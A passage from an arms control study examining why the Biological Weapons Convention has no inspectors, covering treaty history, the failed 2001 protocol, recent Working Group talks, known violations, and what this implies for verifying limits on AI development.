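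The British draft treaty of July 1969 contained a modest substitute for inspectors. If a state complained of a biological attack, the UN Secretary-General would investigate and report to the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union left this provision out of their 1971 drafts. Investigating an attack is much easier than searching a country for a hidden laboratory, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the omission.

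President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons in November 1969 made inspectors less important to Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to use them, but Nixon's civilian advisers argued that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that American work on germ warfare would encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The United States then destroyed its stocks without waiting for a treaty.

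The best evidence about American thinking comes from the Senate's hearings on the treaty in December 1974. Fred Iklé, the director of the American arms control agency, conceded that verification would be limited, but said this mattered less because the ban did not deny the United States a useful military option. Verification was technically difficult, but the United States could tolerate that because it saw little military value in biological weapons. If American generals had expected the weapons to win wars, the same difficulty might have kept the United States out of the treaty.

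The Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together until March 1971. In this period it also resisted foreign inspectors on its territory in most arms control talks. A treaty with inspections would have needed Soviet consent, which was very unlikely. Soviet motives are hard to judge because the country secretly kept developing biological weapons after it signed the Convention.

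France refused to sign the Convention in 1972 because it had no international controls, although France banned biological weapons in its own law that year. It joined only in 1984. The French government knew as much about biology as the British government did, but disagreed with it that an unverified ban was worth having.

Doubt about whether biology could be inspected made it easier for states to leave inspectors out, but it was probably not decisive. Soviet resistance and the low value of biological weapons would likely have led to the same treaty even if inspection had been easy.

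### The protocol of the Ad Hoc Group

VEREX, the expert study of 1992 and 1993, assessed what verification measures could achieve but had no authority to negotiate. In 1994 a special conference of the parties gave that task to a separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, which met from January 1995 to August 2001. The Trench's *Aiming for a future verification system for the BTWC* (2024) describes 1996 as a year of optimism. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, had opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. In March 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth, produced a complete draft protocol of about 200 pages.

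Under the draft, parties would every year declare their biodefence programmes, highest-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A list of agents would help governments decide which sites to declare, but would not narrow the ban in Article I.

Staff from a new organisation would then visit some of the declared sites, chosen at random. The visits would be short and announced in advance, and the host would largely decide what the visitors saw. They were meant more to keep the declarations accurate than to find weapons. As Guthrie (2025) explains in a series of reports on the Geneva talks, a government has less incentive to make accurate declarations if nobody comes to check. Other visits would clear up doubts about a declaration or give a government technical help.

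A party that suspected a serious violation could request an investigation, either in the field after an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak, or at a facility. A majority of the new organisation's executive council would have to approve a facility investigation. The chemical treaty is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it.

A system of annual declarations and visits could not have proved that a country was complying, but it might have deterred some violators. A government with a secret programme would have had to file false declarations every year, keep them consistent, and risk being exposed by a visit.

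### Objections from industry, biodefence and importing countries

The main trade association of American drug makers accepted investigations of well-founded accusations but opposed random visits. Its members compete through secret production methods and microbial strains, and a visitor might learn something valuable to a rival. Microbes are unusually hard to protect as trade secrets because a tiny sample can be enough to grow more. Companies also feared that the public would take any visit as a sign of guilt. The British, Dutch and Canadian trials had suggested that a host could protect its secrets, but they did not persuade the American industry.

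Biodefence officials worried that a full account of a country's defensive research could show which diseases it could not yet protect its troops against. American negotiators therefore pressed for narrower declarations of this work. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects that the government had left out of its yearly reports under the Convention. Officials called the projects defensive, but some arms control specialists thought at least one had broken the treaty. A government with such projects had a strong reason to keep international visitors away, whether or not they were lawful.

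The third dispute was about trade and had very little to do with whether inspectors could find a weapon. Since 1985 some exporting countries have coordinated their controls on chemical and biological goods through an informal arrangement called the Australia Group. Iran, China, Pakistan, Cuba and others objected that members could refuse to sell equipment to countries that had already given up biological weapons. They wanted the protocol to restrain these refusals, but the exporters would not agree. Because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus and its mandate also covered peaceful cooperation, a government could hold up the verification measures to win concessions on trade.

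### The American rejection of July 2001

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would put national security and business secrets at risk, and would undermine export controls. The group dispersed in August without even agreeing on a report of its work. At the Fifth Review Conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties then suspended the conference. The mandate has never formally ended. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes new talks on verification that would leave that mandate in place.

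The American objections were that visits would reveal too little about violations and too much about everything else. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that no deal is possible under these conditions, so the objections are good evidence that the transparency-security trade-off mattered.

They are weaker evidence that biology made the trade-off unavoidable. The visits in the draft were weak partly because negotiators, including the Americans, had spent years limiting them. The draft allowed so little access that it cannot show what a stronger text would have detected. Britain and other European countries were willing to accept the protocol even though they also had drug companies and biodefence laboratories to protect.

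The new American administration also distrusted treaties in other fields. In March 2001 it rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and in December it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A different administration might have accepted the biological weapons protocol or tried to amend it, although the Clinton administration had its own disagreements about the text.

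How far the United States was to blame is still disputed. According to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024), a few states, most vocally China, Iran and Russia, trace the Convention's weaknesses mainly to the American decision. But Guthrie reports that the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who was posted in Geneva at the time and chairs the current talks, has said that delegations were still far apart on many fundamental issues.

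The other parties could also have gone ahead without the United States, as a group of states had done with the 1997 landmine treaty, but they chose not to. A protocol that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less. Some governments may also have been glad to let Washington take the blame for stopping a text they disliked too.

### What governments have wanted since 2022

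After 2001 the parties barely discussed verification for two decades. The Ninth Review Conference put it back on the agenda in 2022 when it created the current Working Group, which received 60 days of meetings over four years. The group's first schedule gave 10 of these days to compliance and verification, more than to any other topic. Littlewood and Lentzos set out the main positions as they stood in 2024, to which the table adds the more recent American ones:

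| Government | Position on verification |
|---|---|
| China | A legally binding agreement, starting with a review of the protocol work of the 1990s |
| Iran | Nothing short of a legally binding agreement, with more technology transfer and fewer sanctions |
| Russia | A legally binding agreement with fixed definitions, lists of agents and equipment, and limits on quantities |
| European Union | National declarations based on the existing yearly reports, and special inspections in serious cases |
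| United Kingdom | Emphasis on effective national laws and other domestic measures |
| United States, 2023–2024 | Compulsory versions of some yearly reports, a way to investigate serious suspicions, and a new organisation |
| United States, 2025–2026 | AI tools, a narrow scope for verification, and doubts about the words "legally binding" |

Russia's proposal for fixed quantity limits conflicts most directly with the features of biology. Material accounting works poorly for living organisms, and most Western governments reject such limits because Article I defines what is banned by its purpose. Insisting on them could therefore block an agreement as effectively as openly opposing inspectors.

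The American paper of November 2024, which six other countries co-sponsored, was more practical. It proposed an organisation whose staff would help governments carry out the treaty and make familiarisation visits to maximum-containment laboratories. Littlewood and Lentzos call it the most concrete proposal from governments in over two decades. These visits would fall far short of UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq, but they would get international staff inside sensitive laboratories.

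The Working Group's draft report of October 2025 recommends setting up another body, an open-ended working group that any party could join, to develop measures for "detecting and deterring non-compliance". The Working Group has not tried to design an inspectorate itself, but the new body would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site measures, investigations and a possible new organisation. The draft also encourages governments to try out measures with industry, and says that verification must not harm the parties' national security, intellectual property or economic development, the same interests over which the protocol failed.

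The new body would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. Unless a special conference met earlier, the parties would decide on its proposals then, 39 years after VEREX finished its work.

Guthrie reports that 20 days of meetings a year for the new body would cost about $600,000, or roughly 30% of the Convention's current annual budget. That puts the whole budget at about $2 million, a small fraction of what the chemical weapons inspectorate spends on verification alone. No technical obstacle stops 189 states from paying more, but it is harder to say what more money would buy. Guthrie points out that doubling spending on inspections does not double confidence in compliance, so governments still have to decide how much verification is enough.

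### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025, President Trump promised an AI system to verify compliance with the Convention, which seemed to reverse a quarter of a century of American policy. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the promise unexpected. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and linked it to risky research that he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic. The remarks were prepared, which suggests that the wider administration had approved them, but neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

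The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the Working Group's session that December. On 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI could support the Convention by helping governments prepare their yearly reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains, detecting biological incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA. At the end of the speech, he called for new thinking that might lead to effective verification measures, but he did not link verification to AI. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep the parties' trust in it.

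This was a small opening, since an American official was again treating verification as a possibility. It also bears on premise 3, because if poor technology were the main obstacle, a government that believed in a better tool would probably offer more verification. The United States promoted the tool but did not propose inspectors. One possible reason is that software that analyses public data requires no access to laboratories, so it avoids much of the exposure Mahley had objected to.

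### The sessions of 2026

By February 2026 the parties had agreed that the next Review Conference should set up the new body on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They disagreed about what it should cover. The United States wanted to limit verification to Article I, the central ban, and Article II, which requires parties to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of them hoped to include Article X's duty to share technology, which would let them use verification to challenge export refusals.

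The delegates also argued about whether the new body should consider "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase the parties had accepted in 2022. Some said verification could never work unless it was binding. Others thought a binding core could be combined with voluntary measures. In August the United States again raised questions about the phrase.

CBW Events describes delegations at the start of the August session refusing in the main hall to approve wording they had already accepted in private, while the chair, Meyer, asked what purpose the private talks served. Small groups made progress later in the week. The verification group, led by a Dutch diplomat, used language from Article I to describe what the new body would discuss, and the parties provisionally accepted almost all of that passage. They left several wider disputes open, including those over the role of consensus and controls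 on transfers.

Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, and a week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the Convention. Russia had also blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting in December 2025, according to The Trench. Yet both countries say they want a legally binding agreement. Technical doubts do not explain this behaviour well, because a government that thought inspection was technically hopeless would have little reason to demand a binding treaty. They may want concessions on sanctions and trade, or may prefer to demand an agreement they do not expect to get.

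Consensus makes failure likely even when almost everyone is willing. Suppose that each of the 189 parties has a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is

0.99¹⁸⁹ ≈ 15%.

Among 40 states, roughly the number that negotiated the chemical treaty, the chance would be about 67%. Real governments influence one another, and few want to be the only one to object, so the odds are probably better. But the calculation shows how a treaty could go without inspectors for decades even though nearly all its members would accept them.

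Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode if the parties did not agree in December. He added, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, that the 2022 conference was still the only one of its kind under any arms control treaty to have ended in consensus. If so, the Convention's recent trouble is partly due to a general failure of arms control diplomacy, which has also affected treaties on weapons that are much easier to count.

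The Working Group's final session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on their report that week, and that a path towards stronger verification was still under discussion. The session was due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*, and its outcome is not yet known. Even complete success would only start a new negotiation about verification, and the Convention would still have no inspectors in the near future.

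### How the chemical treaty got its inspectors

Chemistry, which is also mostly private and dual-use, is the best test of premise 3, and its history helps separate the effect of technology from that of politics. In 1972 states could not agree on any chemical weapons ban, and in 1992 they completed one with intrusive inspections. Chemical technology had not become much easier to inspect in those twenty years, but the politics had changed a great deal.

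Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, which made the danger hard to ignore. In 1987 the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted short-notice inspections in principle. The United States and the Soviet Union also had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons between them, and each wanted to see the other's stocks destroyed. No country had admitted to a biological stockpile when the Ad Hoc Group began, so its members had no comparable destruction to monitor.

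The chemical industry helped partly because it wanted to distance itself from chemical warfare, after Western companies had supplied materials and equipment that Iraq used to make weapons. Industry representatives advised the negotiators for years, took part in trial inspections, and helped shape the rules that protect confidential information. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, they publicly supported a ban. By the time the treaty was ready, many companies knew what an inspection would involve.

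Staying outside would also have been expensive, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. Drug makers stood to gain no comparable commercial benefit from the biological protocol, and their reputation needed less repair.

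| | Chemical treaty | Draft biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks to destroy | Tens of thousands of tonnes | None that any state had declared |
| Recent use in war | Extensive, by Iraq | None on a comparable scale |
| Industry | Leading associations supported it | American drug makers opposed random visits |
| Commercial cost of staying out | Loss of trade in some chemicals | Little |
| Inspection after an accusation | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects | At a facility, needs a majority of the council |

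The United States accepted chemical weapons inspections only with reservations. A 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. American officials and companies therefore had some of the same fears about chemical inspections as about biological ones, but the benefits of the chemical treaty outweighed them.

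A defender of premise 3 can reply that chemistry is easier to inspect than biology. An army needs chemical weapons in bulk, so inspectors can concentrate on plants above a certain output, and material accounting works better for chemicals than for biological agents. A chemical sample rarely contains the means of making more of the product, whereas a sample from a drug plant might. These differences would have made a biological inspectorate weaker and more contentious even if industry had supported it enthusiastically.

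The objections of 2001 were about secrets, trade and weak inspections. These are not among the four features in the argument from biotechnology, and chemistry shares most of those features. Chemistry is less purely a matter of knowledge than biology, but the lack of a scarce ingredient played little part in the objections.

### How much of premise 3 survives

The technological and political explanations overlap. Drug makers opposed visits partly because of what microbes are like, and governments lost little by giving up biological weapons because disease is hard to control on a battlefield. A defender of premise 3 could count both as effects of the technology. That would save the premise but undermine the argument, because low military value is not one of the features AI is supposed to share with biology.

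The evidence for the technical explanation also differs between the three periods:

| Period | Part that technical difficulty played | Main political causes | Would easier inspection have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1972 | Britain and the United States conceded it | Soviet resistance to inspectors; low value of the weapons | Probably not |
| 1995–2001 | It made visits less useful and more revealing | American policy; drug makers; biodefence secrecy; export controls | Possibly |
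| 2022–2026 | Delegates have mostly postponed the question | Consensus rule; sanctions and trade; dispute over binding measures | Not so far |

Premise 3 has its strongest support in the second period, when opponents of inspection based their best arguments on features of biology. If inspectors could have checked a vaccine plant without learning its secrets, the American industry and biodefence officials would have had much less to object to. The administration might have rejected the protocol anyway, and the dispute over exports would have remained.

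The recent talks are harder to interpret. Delegates have argued mainly about law, money, trade and procedure, which suggests that politics is the more immediate obstacle. But they have left the hardest technical questions to a body that does not exist yet. If that body starts work, the old objections about secrecy and weak detection may return, and premise 3 could look stronger in 2032 than it does now.

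Features of biology limited how effective an inspectorate could be, which is one reason the Convention has no inspectors, but probably not the main one. The decision to create an inspectorate belonged to governments, and by 2001 many were prepared to accept a weak system of declarations, visits and investigations. Biology did not prevent them from setting it up. The United States rejected the system, and the other governments did not go ahead without the United States.

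## What states did under a ban without inspectors

The Convention has no inspectors, so since 1975 it has depended on governments choosing to comply and on outsiders happening to learn of violations. The program behind the largest known violation was already growing when the treaty opened for signature.

### The Soviet programme

Leitenberg's 2014 submission to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. They signed the Convention the following April. The submission counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, spread among the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 others.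 Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from about 30,000 to over 50,000, with the higher figure coming from Wasil and colleagues.

Wasil and colleagues also write that the Soviet Union prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Leitenberg found no evidence of a warhead designed to carry them, and concludes that the likely targets were in Europe and China. At least seven or eight Soviet plants were ready to start production within a year of an order, so inspectors looking for a stockpile there might have found nothing.

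Nobody knows why Soviet leaders wanted all this. They may have been motivated partly by a belief that the Americans were cheating too. After Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, US agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that it continued in secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas acknowledge in their history that this may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg himself concluded, from interviews with former officials and scientists, that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Inspectors could at least have given the United States a way to show that it had stopped.

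### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city closed to foreigners, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The first hint abroad appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of an accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site.

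By March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the Sverdlovsk site, and most of the American intelligence community agreed. The committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* inferred from the number of victims that the site had held more of the agent than any peaceful purpose required. The committee was applying the Convention's own test of quantity from thousands of kilometres away. The State Department dissented because, although it accepted that weapons stocks were involved, it did not think anyone had shown current production.

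Some independent scientists were more doubtful of the evidence. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review it, and he was sceptical, partly because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to come to the United States and present the Soviet explanation that tainted meat had caused the outbreak, which he called "completely plausible".

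Meselson changed his mind after Russia let his team visit in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team's paper, shows that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. The visits settled the source of the outbreak, which outsiders had argued about for more than a decade, but not the site's purpose. Meselson thought the leak might have been small enough to come from defensive research, which the Convention permits, while American analysts thought it was far larger.

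### Defectors, denials and visits

The evidence about the programme's purpose came from people inside it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for more than 14 years.

The American and British governments pressed Moscow about the programme in private, in March 1990 and as many as 15 more times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor in the Kremlin, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence to President Bush in February 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States and described the programme's full extent.

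In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Western teams saw several supposedly civilian sites in Russia, and Russian officials visited sites in Britain and the United States, including Pfizer plants. But Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Western governments had more success when they paid to convert many of the civilian institutes to peaceful work. Leitenberg says the access that came with this aid provided assurance that the institutes had really changed.

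Three Russian military laboratories remain closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia can say whether or when the Soviet offensive programme ended. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that Russia may have kept parts of it, but also that the situation may be "better than might be feared". Russia again denies that the Soviet Union ever had such a programme.

### South Africa and the American biodefence projects

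South Africa joined the Convention in 1975 and began a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. An internal inquiry alerted President F. W. de Klerk to the programme in 1992, as apartheid was ending. The United States and Britain protested privately in 1994. The public learned most of the details only in 1998, from hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era.

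The American biodefence projects that *The New York Times* revealed in 2001 are a more ambiguous case. In one, begun about four years earlier, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet, without live agent, to study the threat. Critics pointed out that Article I makes an explicit exception for protective work in its clause on agents, but not in its ban on weapons designed to spread disease for hostile purposes. The government replied that a copy built for defence has no hostile purpose.

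In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce, a Russian general defended work at the Sverdlovsk site in much the same way. He said staff had copied American bombs because they needed to learn how to assess an attack. Either defence could be honest, but the Convention has no body to judge them, so each government's critics believed it had broken the ban, while its allies mostly accepted its explanation.

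### Current accusations

The most detailed public accusations come from the annual compliance report of the U.S. State Department (2025). It concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the Convention. The findings on two other countries are weaker:

| Country | American finding | Country's position |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, inherited from the Soviet Union | No offensive programme ever existed |
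| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme | Said in 2017 that it opposes developing or possessing such weapons |
| Iran | Has not given up its intention to do offensive research; officials struggle to tell its permitted work from forbidden work | Denies seeking such weapons; has reported only "some defensive studies" |
| China | Military toxin research raises concerns; no evidence that it dismantled a programme that ran until at least the late 1980s | Has never declared such a programme |

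In a general statement of policy, China's foreign ministry says the country has always supported a complete ban on weapons of mass destruction.

The unclassified report contains little evidence that an outsider could check. Its findings on Russia rely partly on renovations at a former Soviet weapons institute and on gaps in Russia's yearly reports under the Convention. Both are suspicious, but a government could also renovate a laboratory for defensive work. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game, Despite Offering Little Evidence* criticized an earlier edition on similar grounds.

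The United States has a mixed record in accusing other states of having or using biological weapons. American intelligence was right about Sverdlovsk when a leading independent scientist was wrong. But in the 1980s the United States also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators later found unsubstantiated, and in 2003 it was wrong about Iraq. A State Department report on 2002 and 2003 named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, including Cuba and Syria, according to Arms Control Today. The 2025 report makes no finding on Cuba or Syria under the Convention.

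Russia's main accusation is that Ukraine has worked on biological weapons with American help. In June 2026 the US intelligence director released material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. Within days a Russian general called the material proof that Ukraine had broken the Convention, Maria Feshchuk (2026) reported for the Russian outlet Vesti. Funding a laboratory that handles dangerous organisms does not prove a violation, because hospitals and public health services need such laboratories.

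Official explanations are also still hard to check. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that officials gave conflicting accounts after an employee of a Russian plague institute died in 2026. The death is not evidence of a weapons programme, but other governments have no more right to send investigators than they had in 1979.

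### How well the norm has held

The norm against biological weapons, meaning the shared expectation that no state will have or use them, looks stronger than these cases suggest. No government today says that it has or wants such weapons, including the eight that have not joined the Convention. Since 1975 only three programmes have come to light beyond serious dispute, in the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq. Iraq built its arsenal after signing the Convention but before ratifying it in 1991, so it was not yet a full party. Known use by states has been rare and small in scale, mostly in assassinations. In 1978, for example, Bulgarian agents probably used a toxin to kill the dissident Georgi Markov in London.

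The known biological weapons programmes are a biased sample. The Soviet programme was fully revealed only as the Soviet Union collapsed, South Africa's as apartheid ended, and Iraq's after a military defeat. A stable and secretive government could keep such a programme hidden for much longer. If outsiders learned of half of all programmes, the three known ones would imply about six in total. If they learned of only one in five, there would have been about 15. Even 15 programmes would involve less than a tenth of the world's states, but it is impossible to tell from the record alone which figure is closer. Large-scale use would be harder to hide than possession, so the absence of known attacks is better evidence than the small number of known programmes.

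The treaty is not the only reason states gave up biological weapons. Britain and the United States did so before it existed, mainly because they saw little military use for them. But the Soviet Union evidently saw more use for them, since it prepared to use them in a major war. Chemical weapons are another reason to doubt that low military value is a sufficient explanation. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, notes that they too are generally thought to have little military utility, yet they have killed thousands of people since 1993. The comparison is imperfect, because chemical weapons are easier to aim at a particular place than biological ones.

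Moral revulsion probably matters too. It would explain why governments that have not joined the treaty don't boast of having biological weapons, and perhaps why Soviet leaders lied about theirs even to allies and scientists who were inclined to believe them. Revulsion did not stop the Soviets from building the weapons. Its clearest effect, which the treaty reinforced, was to drive programmes into secrecy, which made it harder for their staff to share skills and learn from mistakes. Even without verification, the ban may therefore have weakened the programmes it failed to prevent.

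### Did missing inspectors permit the cheating?

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of formal verification "permitted cases of non-compliance", and that the Soviet programme went undetected because the Convention relied on states to report on themselves. They base this on a comparison of five agreements, but two of those with inspectors also had serious violations.

Iraq accepted IAEA inspections, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre. Their rules largely limited them to material Iraq had declared, and they missed a secret bomb programme that operated partly at the same centre. UN inspectors with much wider powers uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The government kept some of its weapons and continued to use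 them. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have had links to the programme, compared with the 27 Syria had declared.

| Case | Inspectors under the treaty? | Who found out, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological programme | No | Émigré newspaper reports of an outbreak; a defector in 1989 | 14 years to the defection |
| South African biological programme | No | An internal inquiry; public hearings | 11 years to the inquiry, 17 to the hearings |
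| American biodefence projects (disputed) | No | Journalists | About 4 years |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | Yes | UN inspectors, after a war | About 10 years |
| Iranian secret nuclear sites | Yes | An opposition group | Several years |
| Syrian chemical weapons after 2013 | Yes | Victims, doctors and inspectors; a change of government | Months for attacks, 11 years for some sites |

The table gives little reason to think that routine inspections find hidden programmes quickly. Inspectors made more difference once someone else had raised the alarm. After the Iranian opposition group named secret sites in August 2002, the IAEA visited one of them within about six months. After the first reports from Sverdlovsk, independent scientists waited more than 12 years to investigate there. Governments can also strengthen an existing inspectorate after it fails. Embarrassed by Iraq's hidden nuclear programme,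 they agreed in 1997 on a model for stronger nuclear inspections, whereas the exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme led only to the failed protocol of 2001.

Knowing about a violation does not end it, with or without inspectors. The United States and Britain had a senior insider's account of the Soviet programme from 1989 but could not get it closed. In Syria, inspectors established that the government had used chemical weapons, but Russia protected it with vetoes in the Security Council. In 2022 the State Department named Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as failing to meet their commitments under the chemical treaty, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022). The United States has since accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. As of 2024, the OPCW had not opened an official inspection and considered the evidence "insufficiently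 substantiated" (Wasil et al., 2024).

Inspection systems also need continuing support. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, October 2026) warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The lesson that Wasil and colleagues draw is sound if it means that the Convention had no good way to settle suspicions, but it goes too far if it means that inspectors would have prevented the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union would probably have refused to sign a treaty with intrusive inspections in 1972, and without a treaty it could have built the same weapons legally. Britain and the United States had already decided to give up their biological weapons, so they lost less from the unverified ban than a country that disarmed because it trusted Soviet promises would have.

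### Restraints that would and would not carry over to AI

Low military value is the restraint least likely to apply to AI. A government that secretly broke a limit on AI development might expect a large economic and military advantage. Under the deterrence formula used earlier for biological inspections, only a chance of detection above 90% would deter a government that expected to gain nine times as much from successful cheating as it would lose if caught. Systems that their own makers could not control are a partial exception.

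AI governance also has no general taboo to rely on. Revulsion at using poison and disease as weapons is much older than the Convention, and hardly anyone wants to own such weapons openly, whereas governments boast about their AI. A taboo might still form around a narrow use, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons by itself, but it would do little to restrain the training of more capable models.

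Defectors and journalists would expose some violations of an AI ban, but perhaps too slowly. If they had a 5% chance each year of exposing a secret project, they would have about a 51% chance of exposing it within 14 years (1 − 0.95¹⁴), roughly the time from the Convention's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection. Their chance within two years, which may be long enough to train a new generation of models, would be about 10%. The yearly chance could well be higher for AI, since engineers move between companies and large data centres are hard to hide, but it would have to be about 68% to give a 90% chance of exposure within two years.

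Secrecy would also hamper a state that cheated on an AI ban, though less than it hampered the Soviet Union. A government hiding a large training run could not openly recruit staff or buy chips for it, but its engineers could learn most of what they needed in the lawful AI industry. Soviet weapons scientists had few lawful places to do similar work. A ban would also give other states a clear rule to cite when evidence of cheating emerged, as the Convention did when American and British leaders confronted Gorbachev. Their pressure helped to extract an admission from Moscow in 1992, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

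## The web of prevention

Governments have no biological weapons inspectors, but they license exports of laboratory equipment, regulate who may handle dangerous organisms and watch for unusual outbreaks. Specialists call these overlapping measures the web of prevention. An AI agreement without inspectors would probably depend on similar measures, some of which already exist.

### From deterrence to prevention

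The introduction to *A Web of Prevention* (Feakes, Rappert and McLeish, 2007) traces the idea to Graham Pearson, who ran Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down. In 1993 Pearson argued that no arms control regime was certain to work, so governments should combine it with other measures in a "web of deterrence". The web had four parts: verifiable global arms control, export controls, protective measures, and a determined response to any state that acquired or used the weapons. A violator would have trouble finding suppliers, and its weapon might work poorly against a prepared enemy.

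Pearson later renamed it a "web of reassurance", because the main danger no longer seemed to be a war between East and West. The new version added controls on handling and storing dangerous organisms. Its first part was now a strong ban that reinforced the norm, without the word "verifiable", so the web could be described as complete even if it had no inspectors. Pearson had not given up on inspections, though. The University of Bradford's *Bradford Project on Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)* lists papers by him from May 1998 on both the web and the proposed protocol.

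The International Committee of the Red Cross introduced the phrase "web of prevention" in a 2002 appeal to scientists and governments. It compared the web to fire prevention. A building has alarms, fire doors and extinguishers because any one might fail. The Red Cross also complained that the people involved usually concentrated on a single measure and seldom worked together.

Much of the web dates from after 2001, when the inspection protocol failed and terrorists attacked the United States. Feakes and colleagues report that governments focused almost exclusively on the protocol during the 1990s, and that new initiatives then multiplied. The book that Rappert and McLeish edited in 2007 reflects this change, as most of its chapters are about scientists, universities and exporters and cover subjects such as codes of conduct, whistleblowing and the oversight of research.

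More recent definitions are broader still. In *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (2021), Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, including Pearson, also include measures against laboratory accidents and natural disease. They point out that nobody may know at first whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and that investigators sometimes never find out.

### What many partial controls need in order to work

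Political scientists call governance polycentric when it has many independent centres of decision with overlapping rules. The idea comes from research on American cities, where critics in the 1950s thought dozens of separate local agencies must produce chaos. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) recalls that researchers who compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods never found a large department that gave residents better direct service than the smaller ones nearby.

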